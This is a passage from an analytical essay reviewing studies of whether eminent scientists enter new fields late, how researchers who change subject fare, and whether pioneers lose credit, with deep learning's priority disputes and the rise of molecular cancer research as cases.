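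The result depends heavily on how success is measured. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 more points of similarity, while moving from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking was associated with only about 1.5. Prolific researchers therefore tended to stay with their subjects, and being highly cited made little difference. Because the calculation compares each researcher with themselves in other years and pools the years before and after 2012, it shows that people tend to stick with a subject after a productive year, but it is weaker evidence that eminent researchers were slower than obscure ones to take up deep learning.

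The leaders of deep learning don't fit the timing claim neatly either. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun had worked on neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues thought the approach impractical, and they were senior professors by the time AlexNet appeared in 2012. Anyone who dated the field from AlexNet would conclude that senior scholars had opened it. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) surveyed more than 700 neural network researchers and found that the pioneers included both students and scientists who already held academic posts.

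### Age and tenure

In the largest study of age and new ideas, biomedical papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya analysed the text of 20 million papers for this study, *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019). According to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015), they identified when common words and short phrases first appeared, and counted a paper as building on a new idea if it used a recent one.

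The papers most likely to try out newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. An established scientist may therefore enter a new area early through a student who does most of the work, and it is hard to say which of them entered first. Senior scholars would appear to arrive later if a study counted only first authors than if it counted all authors.

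Other studies measure the age of the papers that scientists cite. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that professors cited increasingly recent work until they were about 40 and increasingly old work after that. But *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that almost all of this kind of difference came from citations to classic works more than ten years old. A senior scholar who enters a new field and cites a few classics from the old one will therefore seem out of date on this measure. The effects can also be small. Cui and colleagues argued that the end of mandatory retirement in the United States had increased reliance on older literature there, but *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objected that American authors cited papers that were on average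 only about three months older than those British authors cited.

Scientists often start working on new topics after they get tenure. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure to five years after. They grouped each person's papers into topics by shared references. After tenure, about two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped one, while nearly everyone kept at least one old topic. Their papers also became more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways.

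This counts somewhat against the idea that established scholars never explore. It is weaker evidence about when they enter a field, because a topic that is new to a professor may be decades old. Many active researchers would also pick up a new topic in any five-year period, with or without tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues describe their findings on novelty as correlations. However, senior scholars can enter a field by adding a topic while keeping their old ones. Someone who can put one student on the new subject gives up much less than the 8 units that the hypothetical senior scholar in the previous section had to give up to move.

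### Do older scientists hold out longer?

Historians and sociologists have tested Planck's view that new truths triumph when their opponents die by looking at who took up a new theory and when. The results give his view little support. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory. Those who still rejected evolution after 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. Among the great majority who had accepted it by then, age made no difference to how quickly they did so.

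In chemistry, H. G. McCann found that authors who used Lavoisier's oxygen theory between 1760 and 1795 tended to be younger than those who didn't. But the first converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger authors adopted the theory faster only after 1785, when it was already winning. Even Planck's own experience is a poor example of his claim that new theories win because their opponents die. His early work on thermodynamics seems to have gained acceptance within little more than ten years, partly thanks to Ludwig Boltzmann, who was 14 years older.

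The most detailed test concerns plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large moving plates. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Peter Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find when each began doing research that assumed continents move. Most geologists rejected this idea until 1966. The few who had adopted it by 1963 were, on average, 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, and the gap was 23 years for those who adopted it in 1964. Then new evidence from the sea floor and earthquakes persuaded many geologists, and the gap shrank and eventually reversed.

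Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and that senior scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists move faster because they have less invested in the old view. This corresponds to the case in the previous section's invented example where a junior waits because they would lose their post if the gamble failed. Messeri's explanation predicts the opposite of Hanson's sequence for ideas that colleagues consider disreputable rather than merely unproven.

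Messeri's study included few early adopters, and plate tectonics was a new theory in an old discipline, so geologists could adopt it without leaving their field. The conclusion also depends on when the field began. Senior geologists were among the first to arrive if it began in the early 1960s. But Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, had proposed some fifty years earlier that continents drift, and geologists were fiercely hostile to the idea. His mechanism was wrong, and plate tectonics replaced it with a different one. If the field began with him, an outsider opened it and eminent geologists came decades later.

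### The fields that never took off

All of these studies look mainly or entirely at ideas that succeeded. Singh and colleagues required each field to have at least ten years of activity and a single clear peak. ArXiv's administrators also consider how many people already work on a subject, among other things, before they create a new label for it. Morgan and colleagues chose topics that had spread widely. Packalen and Bhattacharya started from common phrases, which leaves out most of the new terms that nobody else used. Historians study oxygen, evolution and plate tectonics because those theories were accepted.

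Survivorship bias makes early entrants look wiser than they were. Some young scientists joined a successful field in its first year, but others of the same age made similar bets on subjects that led nowhere. Many of the latter have probably left research, which also removes them from the data. Bao and colleagues found that researchers who stopped publishing at the two machine learning conferences after 2012 were disproportionately junior, unproductive and little cited. Gautheron's sample included only physicists with at least five papers in both periods, and Tripodi and colleagues studied only scholars who had got tenure.

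Leaving out failed fields can also distort estimates of when eminent scholars arrive, because their support may help a field succeed. Suppose that 100 new subjects appear and that an eminent scholar is among the first people in 10 of them. If 4 of those 10 take off, but only 6 of the other 90 do, then 40% of the successful fields had an eminent early entrant, compared with 10% of all the subjects. Someone who studied only the successes would think that eminent scholars arrive early four times as often as they do. The bias could also go the other way if eminent scholars try many odd ideas as sidelines and drop them quickly, because most of their early entries would then be into fields that no dataset contains.

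To avoid this, researchers could list new terms or problems as they appear, record the standing of everyone who works on them in the first few years, and then wait to see which ones grow. Until someone does, the evidence supports a weaker claim than Hanson's. Prolific researchers with large networks tend to stay close to what they know, so they are probably scarcer in a field's first years than later on. But the studies of age give mixed results, and none of this research shows that the most eminent scholars usually wait until a field looks promising.

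## Do eminent newcomers improve a field or hold it back?

Two large studies bear on the claim that established newcomers' work falls short of their reputation, and their findings seem to conflict. One found that papers do worse the further their authors have moved from their earlier subjects. The other found that newcomers revived areas of biomedicine after the leading scientists there died.

### Measuring how far researchers move

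In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, a 2025 article in *Nature*, Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each paper departed from its authors' recent work, a move they call a pivot. They counted how often the paper cited each journal and compared these counts with those from each author's papers of the previous three years. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts, so it is 0 if the journals appear in the same proportions and 1 if the two sets have no journal in common.

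Suppose a biologist's recent papers cite a genetics journal 30 times and a cell biology journal 40 times. A new paper cites the cell biology journal 30 times and an epidemiology journal 40 times. Multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding the results gives (30 × 0) + (40 × 30) + (0 × 40) = 1,200. Each set of counts has a length of √(30² + 40²) = 50, so the similarity is 1,200 ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.48, and the pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If a paper has several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' scores.

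Three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020 serve as examples. One had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza and scored 0.51. The third had written about the concentration of crime in cities before publishing on forecasting the pandemic, and scored 0.95.

The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those with the largest. Larger pivots were associated with fewer hits in 93.5% of fields, and in most of them the relationship grew steeper over the decades. Patents showed the same pattern.

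Low-pivot papers were also three to seven times as likely as high-pivot ones to reach the very top of the citation ranking, including the top 0.1%, so occasional breakthroughs don't seem to make up for the low success rate of bold moves. If the 2.2% hit rate applies to the 5% of papers with the largest pivots, it amounts to about 28,000 hits, so successful newcomers are still easy to find.

These figures leave out work that never reached a journal, so Hill and colleagues also tracked 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before publication) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published in a journal or similar outlet within five years, compared with only about two-thirds of those with the largest, a rate about 35% lower. The citation gap between published papers therefore understates how much harder it is to succeed after a large move.

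### Is the penalty due to the move or to the people who move?

Researchers who change subject may differ from those who stay. If people whose work is going badly are more likely to move, their papers would do worse even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same author, published from 2005 to 2010. Across all authors, a complete pivot was associated with a 7.5 percentage point lower chance of a hit. Among papers by the same person, the gap was 4.1 points, so differences between people accounted for nearly half of it. Among papers by the same person in the same journal, it was 3.1 points. Neither the journal's prestige nor the author's general ability can easily explain the remaining gap.

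The penalty was also slightly steeper later in careers. Hill and colleagues' estimates for papers from 2010 show how much this matters for two hypothetical researchers, one 5 years into a career and the other 30.

| | 5 years into a career | 30 years into a career |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit with no pivot | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Chance of a hit after a complete pivot | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Senior researchers have a clear advantage in their own field and none after a complete move to another. This is the study's best support for the quality claim, because anyone who judged them by their past work would expect too much. But career length is a poor measure of eminence. The steeper penalty for senior researchers also disappeared when Hill and colleagues compared people only with themselves, among authors who had been equally productive in the previous three years. The penalty for a complete pivot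 was then 3.1 points for those at least 10 years into their careers and 5.0 points for those in their first 3 years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The penalty may arise because people who move lose their contacts and reputation. Applicants to doctoral programmes have little of either to lose, yet *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that those who applied in a different discipline from their earlier one were less likely to get in. A letter of recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. This suggests that prejudice against outsiders doesn't fully explain the lower admission rate, because students admitted despite such prejudice should have been unusually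 good. Lack of training in the subject plausibly explains their results, though departments may also give them less help.

### When events force or tempt researchers to move

To get closer to cause and effect, Hill and colleagues studied researchers who had an outside reason to change direction. When a journal retracts a paper, usually because the results are unreliable, researchers building on it may need to find something else to work on. Hill and colleagues identified 13,455 retracted papers and about 165,000 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not written it. They compared these researchers with a similar number who had cited other papers from the same journals and years and had published at similar rates.

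After the retraction, the affected researchers' pivots grew by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.4 percentage points. About 18,500 of them had cited the retracted paper at least twice, and presumably depended on it more. Their pivots grew by 0.037 and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 points.

The fall is what one would expect if moving lowers the impact of a person's work, but it is surprisingly large for such small moves. At that rate, a complete pivot would lead to a fall of about 19 points, against 3 to 8 in the ordinary comparisons. Researchers who have to move may do worse than those who choose to. The retraction may also have harmed them in other ways, such as by depriving them of a result they needed.

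A smaller test in psychology has this problem more severely. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 published studies, and 64 failed. Hill and colleagues found 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies. Their pivots grew by only 0.014, but their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the larger pivots caused the whole fall, a complete pivot would lower the chance by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but something other than the move probably explains part of the fall.

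COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to move into a new subject. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on the disease with 2.63 million others from 2020, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025). The papers were too recent to judge by citations, so they judged each one by the share of its journal's earlier articles that had become hits. COVID-19 papers did better than others, but their advantage shrank the further researchers had moved from their previous work, and this penalty offset most of the benefit of working on a hot topic.

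The study's closest case to eminent people entering a new field is the move into COVID-19 research. In more than 80% of fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 were on average older and more highly cited than those who did not. They also worked in larger teams than usual and with more new collaborators. The penalty appeared in large and small teams, with and without new collaborators, and with and without grants. But it was less consistent for COVID-19 papers, where larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 59.5% of fields, against 89.5% for other papers from the same year. Hill and colleagues also did not compare eminent newcomers with obscure ones who had moved equally far, which is the comparison needed to test the quality claim. And journals were so eager for work on the pandemic in 2020 that acceptance by a good one may be weaker evidence than usual of a paper's quality.

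Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction seems to put researchers at a disadvantage, "at least initially". Pivots are measured against only the previous three years, so someone who moves into a new field and stays there will soon be citing much the same journals from one paper to the next, and their pivots will be small again. The study therefore measures how well people do while they are moving. It does not follow eminent newcomers to see whether they do excellent work in the new field ten years later.

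### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues' study of scientists' deaths grew out of a disagreement that Azoulay and Graff Zivin describe in an essay for ProMarket, a blog on competition. After a talk by a renowned scientist in 2003, Azoulay remarked that the speaker's brilliance must raise the level of everyone around him. Graff Zivin thought the speaker might be taking too much of the money and attention.

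Their study began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

The study defines fields very narrowly. For each paper that a star published as last author in their last five years, Azoulay and colleagues used software from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find articles on similar subjects. The software matches articles by keywords and by the words in their titles and abstracts, not by their authors or citations. Each paper and its related articles make up one subfield. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, published a paper in *Science* in 1998 on how yeast forms spores, and its subfield contains 72 related articles.

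Azoulay and colleagues compared the 452 stars' 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. Matched papers came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and their star authors were of similar age. One match for Herskowitz's paper was an article on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, who earned his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. Publication in the two groups of subfields followed similar trends before the deaths, which makes it more likely that the deaths caused the later differences.

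After a star died, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the additional papers had made up for the lost ones. The increase was much larger among papers that went on to be highly cited.

| Citation rank among biomedical papers from the same year | Change in papers by people who had never written with the star |
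|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the three lower groups are small enough to be due to chance. Sudden deaths are the best test, because a star with a long illness can prepare successors. In an appendix to the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues report that the overall increase was small and uncertain after sudden deaths, but that the increase among the most highly cited papers was about 40% whether or not the death was expected. The evidence for an increase in outsiders' important papers is therefore stronger than the evidence for an increase in their total output.

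Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They were rarely beginners, since only about 1% of the articles in these subfields came from scientists publishing their first paper, and they were disproportionately likely to become stars later. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing within the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that these newcomers overturned the subfield's prevailing beliefs.

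### How a star keeps others out

Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence for one obvious explanation, that stars had used their power over grants and journals to block rivals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedicine, and another three had edited journals.

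Azoulay and colleagues think the star's presence alone deterred outsiders. An outsider with a new approach could expect to compete with the person who knew the subject best, and might reasonably work on something else. In line with this, papers by outsiders rose by about 13% after the deaths of stars with above-average citations. The rise after the deaths of other stars was about 4%, which could be chance.

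The star's former collaborators may have had more direct control over who entered. Outsiders entered less in subfields where more of these collaborators sat on grant panels or edited journals, which Azoulay and colleagues inferred from whether they had written editorials. Outsiders also entered less where the remaining researchers often wrote papers together. Many of these differences are too uncertain to rely on individually, and subfields with powerful collaborators may also differ from others in other ways.

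Old age does not explain the results. The deaths of stars aged 60 or younger account for most of the effect, and the deaths of older stars made little difference. Planck's remark about opponents dying off would suggest the reverse. A scientist at the height of a career may be more daunting to compete with than one close to retirement.

The newcomers published more in the dead star's subfield and less elsewhere, with no increase in their total output, so at least part of that subfield's gain was a loss to others. The working paper concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long" but are very unlikely to be bad for science overall. The published article is more cautious and calls the implications for social welfare ambiguous.

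### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

The two studies define newcomers differently. For Azoulay and colleagues, an outsider is someone with few or no earlier papers in a subfield, which may contain fewer than a hundred articles. A geneticist who had spent ten years on yeast cell division could count as an outsider to the work on yeast spores. That geneticist would still cite many of the same journals, and so might have a pivot of only 0.2 or 0.3. Many of the outsiders who revived subfields may therefore have made the modest moves that Hill and colleagues found to carry the smallest penalty. Calculating their pivot scores would show whether they did.

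The studies also measure different things, since Hill and colleagues estimate how likely each paper is to succeed, whereas Azoulay and colleagues count how many papers of each kind a subfield receives. Suppose outsiders write 100 papers in a subfield and two become hits. If a star's death attracts another 100 papers of the same quality, the subfield gets four hits instead of two, even though every newcomer still faces poor odds. In Azoulay and colleagues' data, however, hits rose by a larger proportion than papers in general, so the people who entered after a death must also have done better work, on average, than earlier outsiders.

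Selection is a likely reason for that. Researchers with good prospects elsewhere have the least reason to challenge a star, so they may be the ones who stay away until the star is gone. They also choose subfields where their methods might help. By contrast, the researchers in the retraction study had to leave a failed line of work, whether or not they had a good idea for another.

Finally, a move can be bad for the researcher but good for the new field. A physicist who would have written an excellent paper in physics may write only a decent one in biology, but biologists may still learn something from it that none of them would have thought of. Comparing physicists' papers before and after the move will show a loss, even though biology might be better off than it would have been without them.

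### Established fields and young ones

Both studies are mostly about fields that already had many researchers. Neither compares the progress of a young field that eminent people entered with that of a similar field they ignored. The deaths show what happens when a field loses a leader, but the arrival of an eminent newcomer might not have the opposite effect. A newcomer has no group of former students there at first, and the people already in the field may know more about it. The deterrent effect would become a concern later, if the newcomer settled in and others came to see the subject as the newcomer's own.

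The effect may also be weaker in growing fields. In their appendix, Azoulay and colleagues split subfields into two halves by the share of their papers that had appeared in the five years before the star's death. In the more active subfields, the increase in outsiders' papers after the death was about half as large as in the less active ones, and it could have been due to chance. A busy new field may have enough problems to work on that one famous person deters few others.

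In their ProMarket essay, Azoulay and Graff Zivin suggest that a leader who controls entry could help a field at the start. Researchers make faster progress if they share assumptions and methods instead of arguing about the basics in every paper. The prospect of leading a field might also persuade people to take the risk of opening one. Neither argument rests on data from young fields, and the second applies more to pioneers than to eminent people who come later.

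Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's worth in both studies, and the direction of the error is unclear. A famous newcomer's reputation can raise citations, which would hide part of the pivot penalty. But specialists in the new field may not know the newcomer or read the journals where the paper appears, so good work may get too few citations. Hill and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using other measures. They found that later patents cited high-pivot papers less often, and that high-pivot patents raised their owners' share prices less. Investors have little reason to care whether an inventor is new to a subject, so academics' prejudice against newcomers can't easily explain the share-price result.

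The pivot measure works less well in parts of computer science. Researchers there publish much of their work at conferences, and databases often treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so someone who has not changed subject can seem to cite new sources every year. Hill and colleagues suspect this is why distributed computing and computer hardware were among the ten fields where larger pivots were associated with more hits.

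## Do the pioneers lose the credit?

In *Connections Versus Insight*, a short blog post, Hanson warns academics not to expect a reward for working on a subject well before it is fashionable. He argues that starting that early shows insight, but also shows that someone lacks the power to start a fashion and the connections to hear about one in time, and that most people care more about power and connections than about insight.

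One of his readers asked for examples of researchers who did important work on an unfashionable topic that later became fashionable, but got no credit for it. The reader suspected such cases were rare, because people who crowd into a popular topic have to cite the important work that came before them.

Another reader thought a different pattern was more typical. A young scientist publishes a new idea and hardly anyone notices. A better-known scientist takes it up, the idea spreads, and the better-known one gets most of the invitations and citations. Once the field is established, people look more closely at where the idea came from, and histories of the field recognise the young scientist's paper as the original. On this account, a pioneer who has little credit after five years might have it after thirty. He added that low status only partly explains the early neglect, because original papers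 are often unclear or use unfamiliar notation.

Hanson then narrowed his claim. He meant that someone with insight but no power or connections would, on average, have been better rewarded for working on something else, counting the years before the topic became fashionable as well as the years after. That could be true even if pioneers eventually get full recognition, because the citations may come after they have left research, when a professorship is no longer any use to them.

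### How often people cite the first papers

The first papers in a field tend to keep their lead in citations, according to Newman's *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008). Newman used a model in which each new paper cites earlier papers at random, favouring those that already have many citations. In the model, the first papers get cited because there is little else to cite, and those citations then attract more. The model does not include how good a paper is or who wrote it.

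Newman fitted the model to 2,407 papers on networks, mostly in physics, from 1998 to 2008. The fitted model predicts an average of about 6.38 × (1/t^0.78 − 1) citations for a paper, where t is its place in the order of publication, from 0 for the first to 1 for the latest. That gives 32 citations for a paper a tenth of the way through and fewer than 5 for one halfway through. In the data, the first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations, the second tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08.

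Newman found a similar advantage in a branch of particle physics, but none for early papers on stem cells in the adult brain, because that topic had developed within a larger field with plenty of older papers to cite.

A forgotten pioneer would be very unlikely to appear in these data, however, because Newman collected only five early papers that were already well cited and the papers that cited them. The data exclude early papers that cited none of the five, including anything published before them.

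The history of the model itself shows that these data can leave out earlier work in other fields. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, proposed the model to explain citations decades before the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert independently proposed a similar process in 1999. They called it preferential attachment, and their paper is one of Newman's five. Social scientists had been studying networks for much longer than physicists, but the two groups rarely cited each other, so the "first movers" in these data are the first physicists to arrive. Newman does credit Price with the model, which fits the second reader's account of late recognition.

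### The same paper under a famous name

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same paper under different names to separate the effect of an author's fame from the quality of the work. Two members of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written the paper. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 people to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports.

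The cleanest comparison involves 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author. They learned the name, if there was one, only from the manuscript.

| Author shown on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers also judged whether the paper's information was new. Compared with reviewers who saw no name, those who saw Smith's were more inclined to say it was, and those who saw Inoua's were less inclined. This result is the most relevant to credit, because the same findings looked more original when a famous person seemed to have produced them.

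Unknown authors may face a smaller disadvantage when the invitation to review names them. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to read it judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later, and the remaining gap between his paper and the anonymous one could be due to chance. Smith kept his advantage, and naming him in the invitation also made people more willing to review the paper. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed, compared with 30.7% when the invitation named nobody.

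This was one paper in one journal, and Smith was already famous among economists. Reviewers might be less favorable to an eminent physicist submitting a first paper in finance. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences, found that people new to a conference contributed a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see authors' names. Eminent scholars entering a field are newcomers too, so showing names may help them less than it helps the field's existing leaders.

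Reviewers don't seem to object much to novelty itself. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined submissions to 49 journals and found little connection between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. The more novel papers also got slightly more citations in their first year. So a pioneer's difficulty with reviewers may come more from being unknown than from being original.

### What an appointment does to older papers

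Fame has a smaller effect on citations to papers that are already in print. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedicine. The appointment brings prestige and a generous research budget. The money may improve a scientist's later work but not papers already published, so a rise in citations to those papers should reflect the prestige.

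The study matched 3,636 of these older papers with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not the appointment. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors, and had almost the same citation history up to the appointment. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear gain afterwards. Those from the year before gained about 3 extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years, an increase of about 35% over the matched papers' average total of 68. That is enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. *Management Science* published a later version in 2014, and Grant, reporting on it in *The Scientist*, put the gain for papers from just before the appointment at 12%.

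The gain was larger for papers on newer subjects, papers that drew on other fields and papers in less prestigious journals. Readers had less information for judging these papers, and papers in a young field often share these traits. But scientists who were already highly cited gained very little, so the study is no evidence that one more honour for a very famous newcomer would draw many more readers to their older papers.

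Both studies show that an author's name affects how much attention work gets, but neither shows that pioneers are overlooked. The reviewers in the first study were judging one paper and had no earlier claim to compare it with. The extra citations in the second may not have reduced anyone else's, and some readers may have followed the winners' references back to less famous people. A better test would be to find cases where an eminent scientist built on an obscure person's result and then won a prize, and check whether citations to the obscure paper rose or fell afterward.

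### Deep learning and its earlier pioneers

Deep learning seems at first to contradict the claim that pioneers lose the credit. It uses neural networks, which are made of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), funding dried up after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described the limits of early networks in a 1969 book. Research revived in the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s American banks were using networks to read handwritten digits on cheques. Many researchers still doubted that anyone could train large networks with many layers, until Hinton and others found ways to do it in the 2000s.

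Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks while the approach was out of favour, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

The dispute is about their predecessors. Jürgen Schmidhuber, himself a pioneer of neural networks, argued the predecessors' case in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a post on a machine learning mailing list announcing a discussion about the Nobel Prize. He called the award a "Nobel Prize for plagiarism", though he allowed that some of the alleged plagiarism may have been unintentional. The Academy's background paper acknowledges only some of the earlier work.

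| Earlier work | Later, better-known work | What the Academy's paper does |
|---|---|---|
| Shun-ichi Amari's network for storing patterns, 1972 | Hopfield's network, 1982 | Lists Amari's paper but doesn't name him in the text |
| Backpropagation, by Seppo Linnainmaa (1970) and Paul Werbos (1982) | David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, 1986 | Credits unnamed "others" and lists both papers |
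| Kunihiko Fukushima's network for recognising images, 1980 | LeCun and colleagues, 1989 | Names Fukushima as the source of the design |
| Layer-by-layer training, by Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, 1965 | Hinton and colleagues, 2006 | Leaves the earlier work out |

Hopfield's case is closest to Hanson's story because he was an eminent newcomer. Before 1982 he was known for research on how electrons move between biological molecules and how biochemical reactions correct errors. His network restores a stored pattern from a damaged version, such as a word from a misspelling. Each unit switches on if the weighted sum of the signals from the other units is above zero, and off otherwise. Units that were on together in the stored patterns have stronger connections. If the connections are equally strong in both directions and the units update one at a time, a quantity resembling the energy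 of a magnet never rises. The network therefore settles into a stable state, ideally the stored pattern closest to where it started.

Schmidhuber argues that Amari's network did essentially the same thing as Hopfield's ten years earlier. He says Hopfield cited later papers by Amari on another subject but not the paper on this network, and still left it out of a 2007 survey of "Hopfield networks".

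Even Schmidhuber accepts that Hopfield added an analysis of how much the network can store and a proof that it settles when its units update one at a time. He considers these additions minor, partly because modern AI systems update their units in parallel. The Academy gives much more weight to Hopfield's use of energy, which helped the model to spread by allowing physicists to study it with mathematics they had developed for disordered magnets. Whether Amari lost credit he deserved therefore depends partly on whether the important discovery was the network or its physics. A physics committee had an obvious reason to prefer the physics, but it could have included Amari, because up to three people can share a Nobel Prize.

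The dates are clearer for backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. It works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, so that training can adjust them all. As Schmidhuber noted in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Linnainmaa described the method in a master's thesis that wasn't about neural networks. Werbos later applied it to them. The Academy accepts that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" it, but considers it more important that they showed what it could do. With an extra layer of units between input and output, their networks learned tasks that are impossible without one. Cheaper computing helped. Schmidhuber estimated that its cost fell about a thousandfold between 1970 and 1985.

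Linnainmaa doesn't meet the first of the reader's four conditions, because neural networks weren't his subject. Werbos comes closer. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Werbos had priority but marketed his work badly. Marcus points out that Voltaire promoted Newton's discoveries on the Continent without becoming their discoverer. Backpropagation was also not the official reason for Hinton's Nobel Prize, as someone replied in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* (2024), a discussion on a neuroscience mailing list. The official reason was the Boltzmann machine, an extension of Hopfield's network that learns the statistics of a set of patterns.

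Schmidhuber's own standard of priority is hard to apply because almost any idea has precursors if one looks back far enough. He traces backpropagation to the chain rule of calculus, which he dates to Leibniz's work in 1676, and Hopfield's network to a model of magnets from the 1920s. An early paper meets the reader's third condition only if it was important, and it is hard to argue that a paper mattered to a field if nobody there used it. But researchers can pick up an idea from colleagues without reading the paper it came from.

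Schmidhuber also has a personal stake, because the work he says Hinton should have cited includes his own from 1991. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he claims that his diploma thesis contained the first published concrete algorithms for AI that improves itself, now a popular subject at AI companies. Still, the Academy's reference list supports several of the dates he gives.

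Most of the people in these disputes lost credit to other neural network researchers. Only Hopfield clearly brought a reputation from another field, so deep learning offers one plausible case of an established newcomer taking credit from pioneers, and the two sides disagree about what he added. Hinton's prizes don't refute Hanson's narrower claim about rewards over a whole career. Testing that claim would require comparing the careers of everyone who foresaw the promise of neural networks, including those who gave up when the money ran out after 1969, with the careers of similar people who chose a safer subject.

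## How does a rush of newcomers change what a field studies?

Newcomers often change a field by choosing problems that suit their existing tools, as physicists did with Hopfield's network. Others continue their earlier work and relabel it in the new field's terms. If enough people arrive, the number of papers alone may keep researchers' attention on what is already well known.

Any of these can happen without eminent newcomers, so a change in a field's questions is not enough to support the content claim.

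### How cancer became a disease of the genes

In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura defined a scientific bandwagon as a situation in which many people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. She studied American cancer research up to 1986 through interviews, documents and visits to laboratories. Until the mid-1970s, immunologists, endocrinologists, biochemists and others studied cancer mostly in cells and whole organisms. Molecular biologists played little part because they had no good way to manipulate animal or human DNA.

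Recombinant DNA techniques let researchers cut, copy and move genes between organisms. At first only specialists could make them work. By the early 1980s companies sold the materials by mail order, a laboratory manual set out the steps like recipes, and machines did some of the routine tasks. Walter Gilbert, who co-invented a method of sequencing DNA, gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced anything. Within seven months the student had worked out about 1,000 letters of its code.

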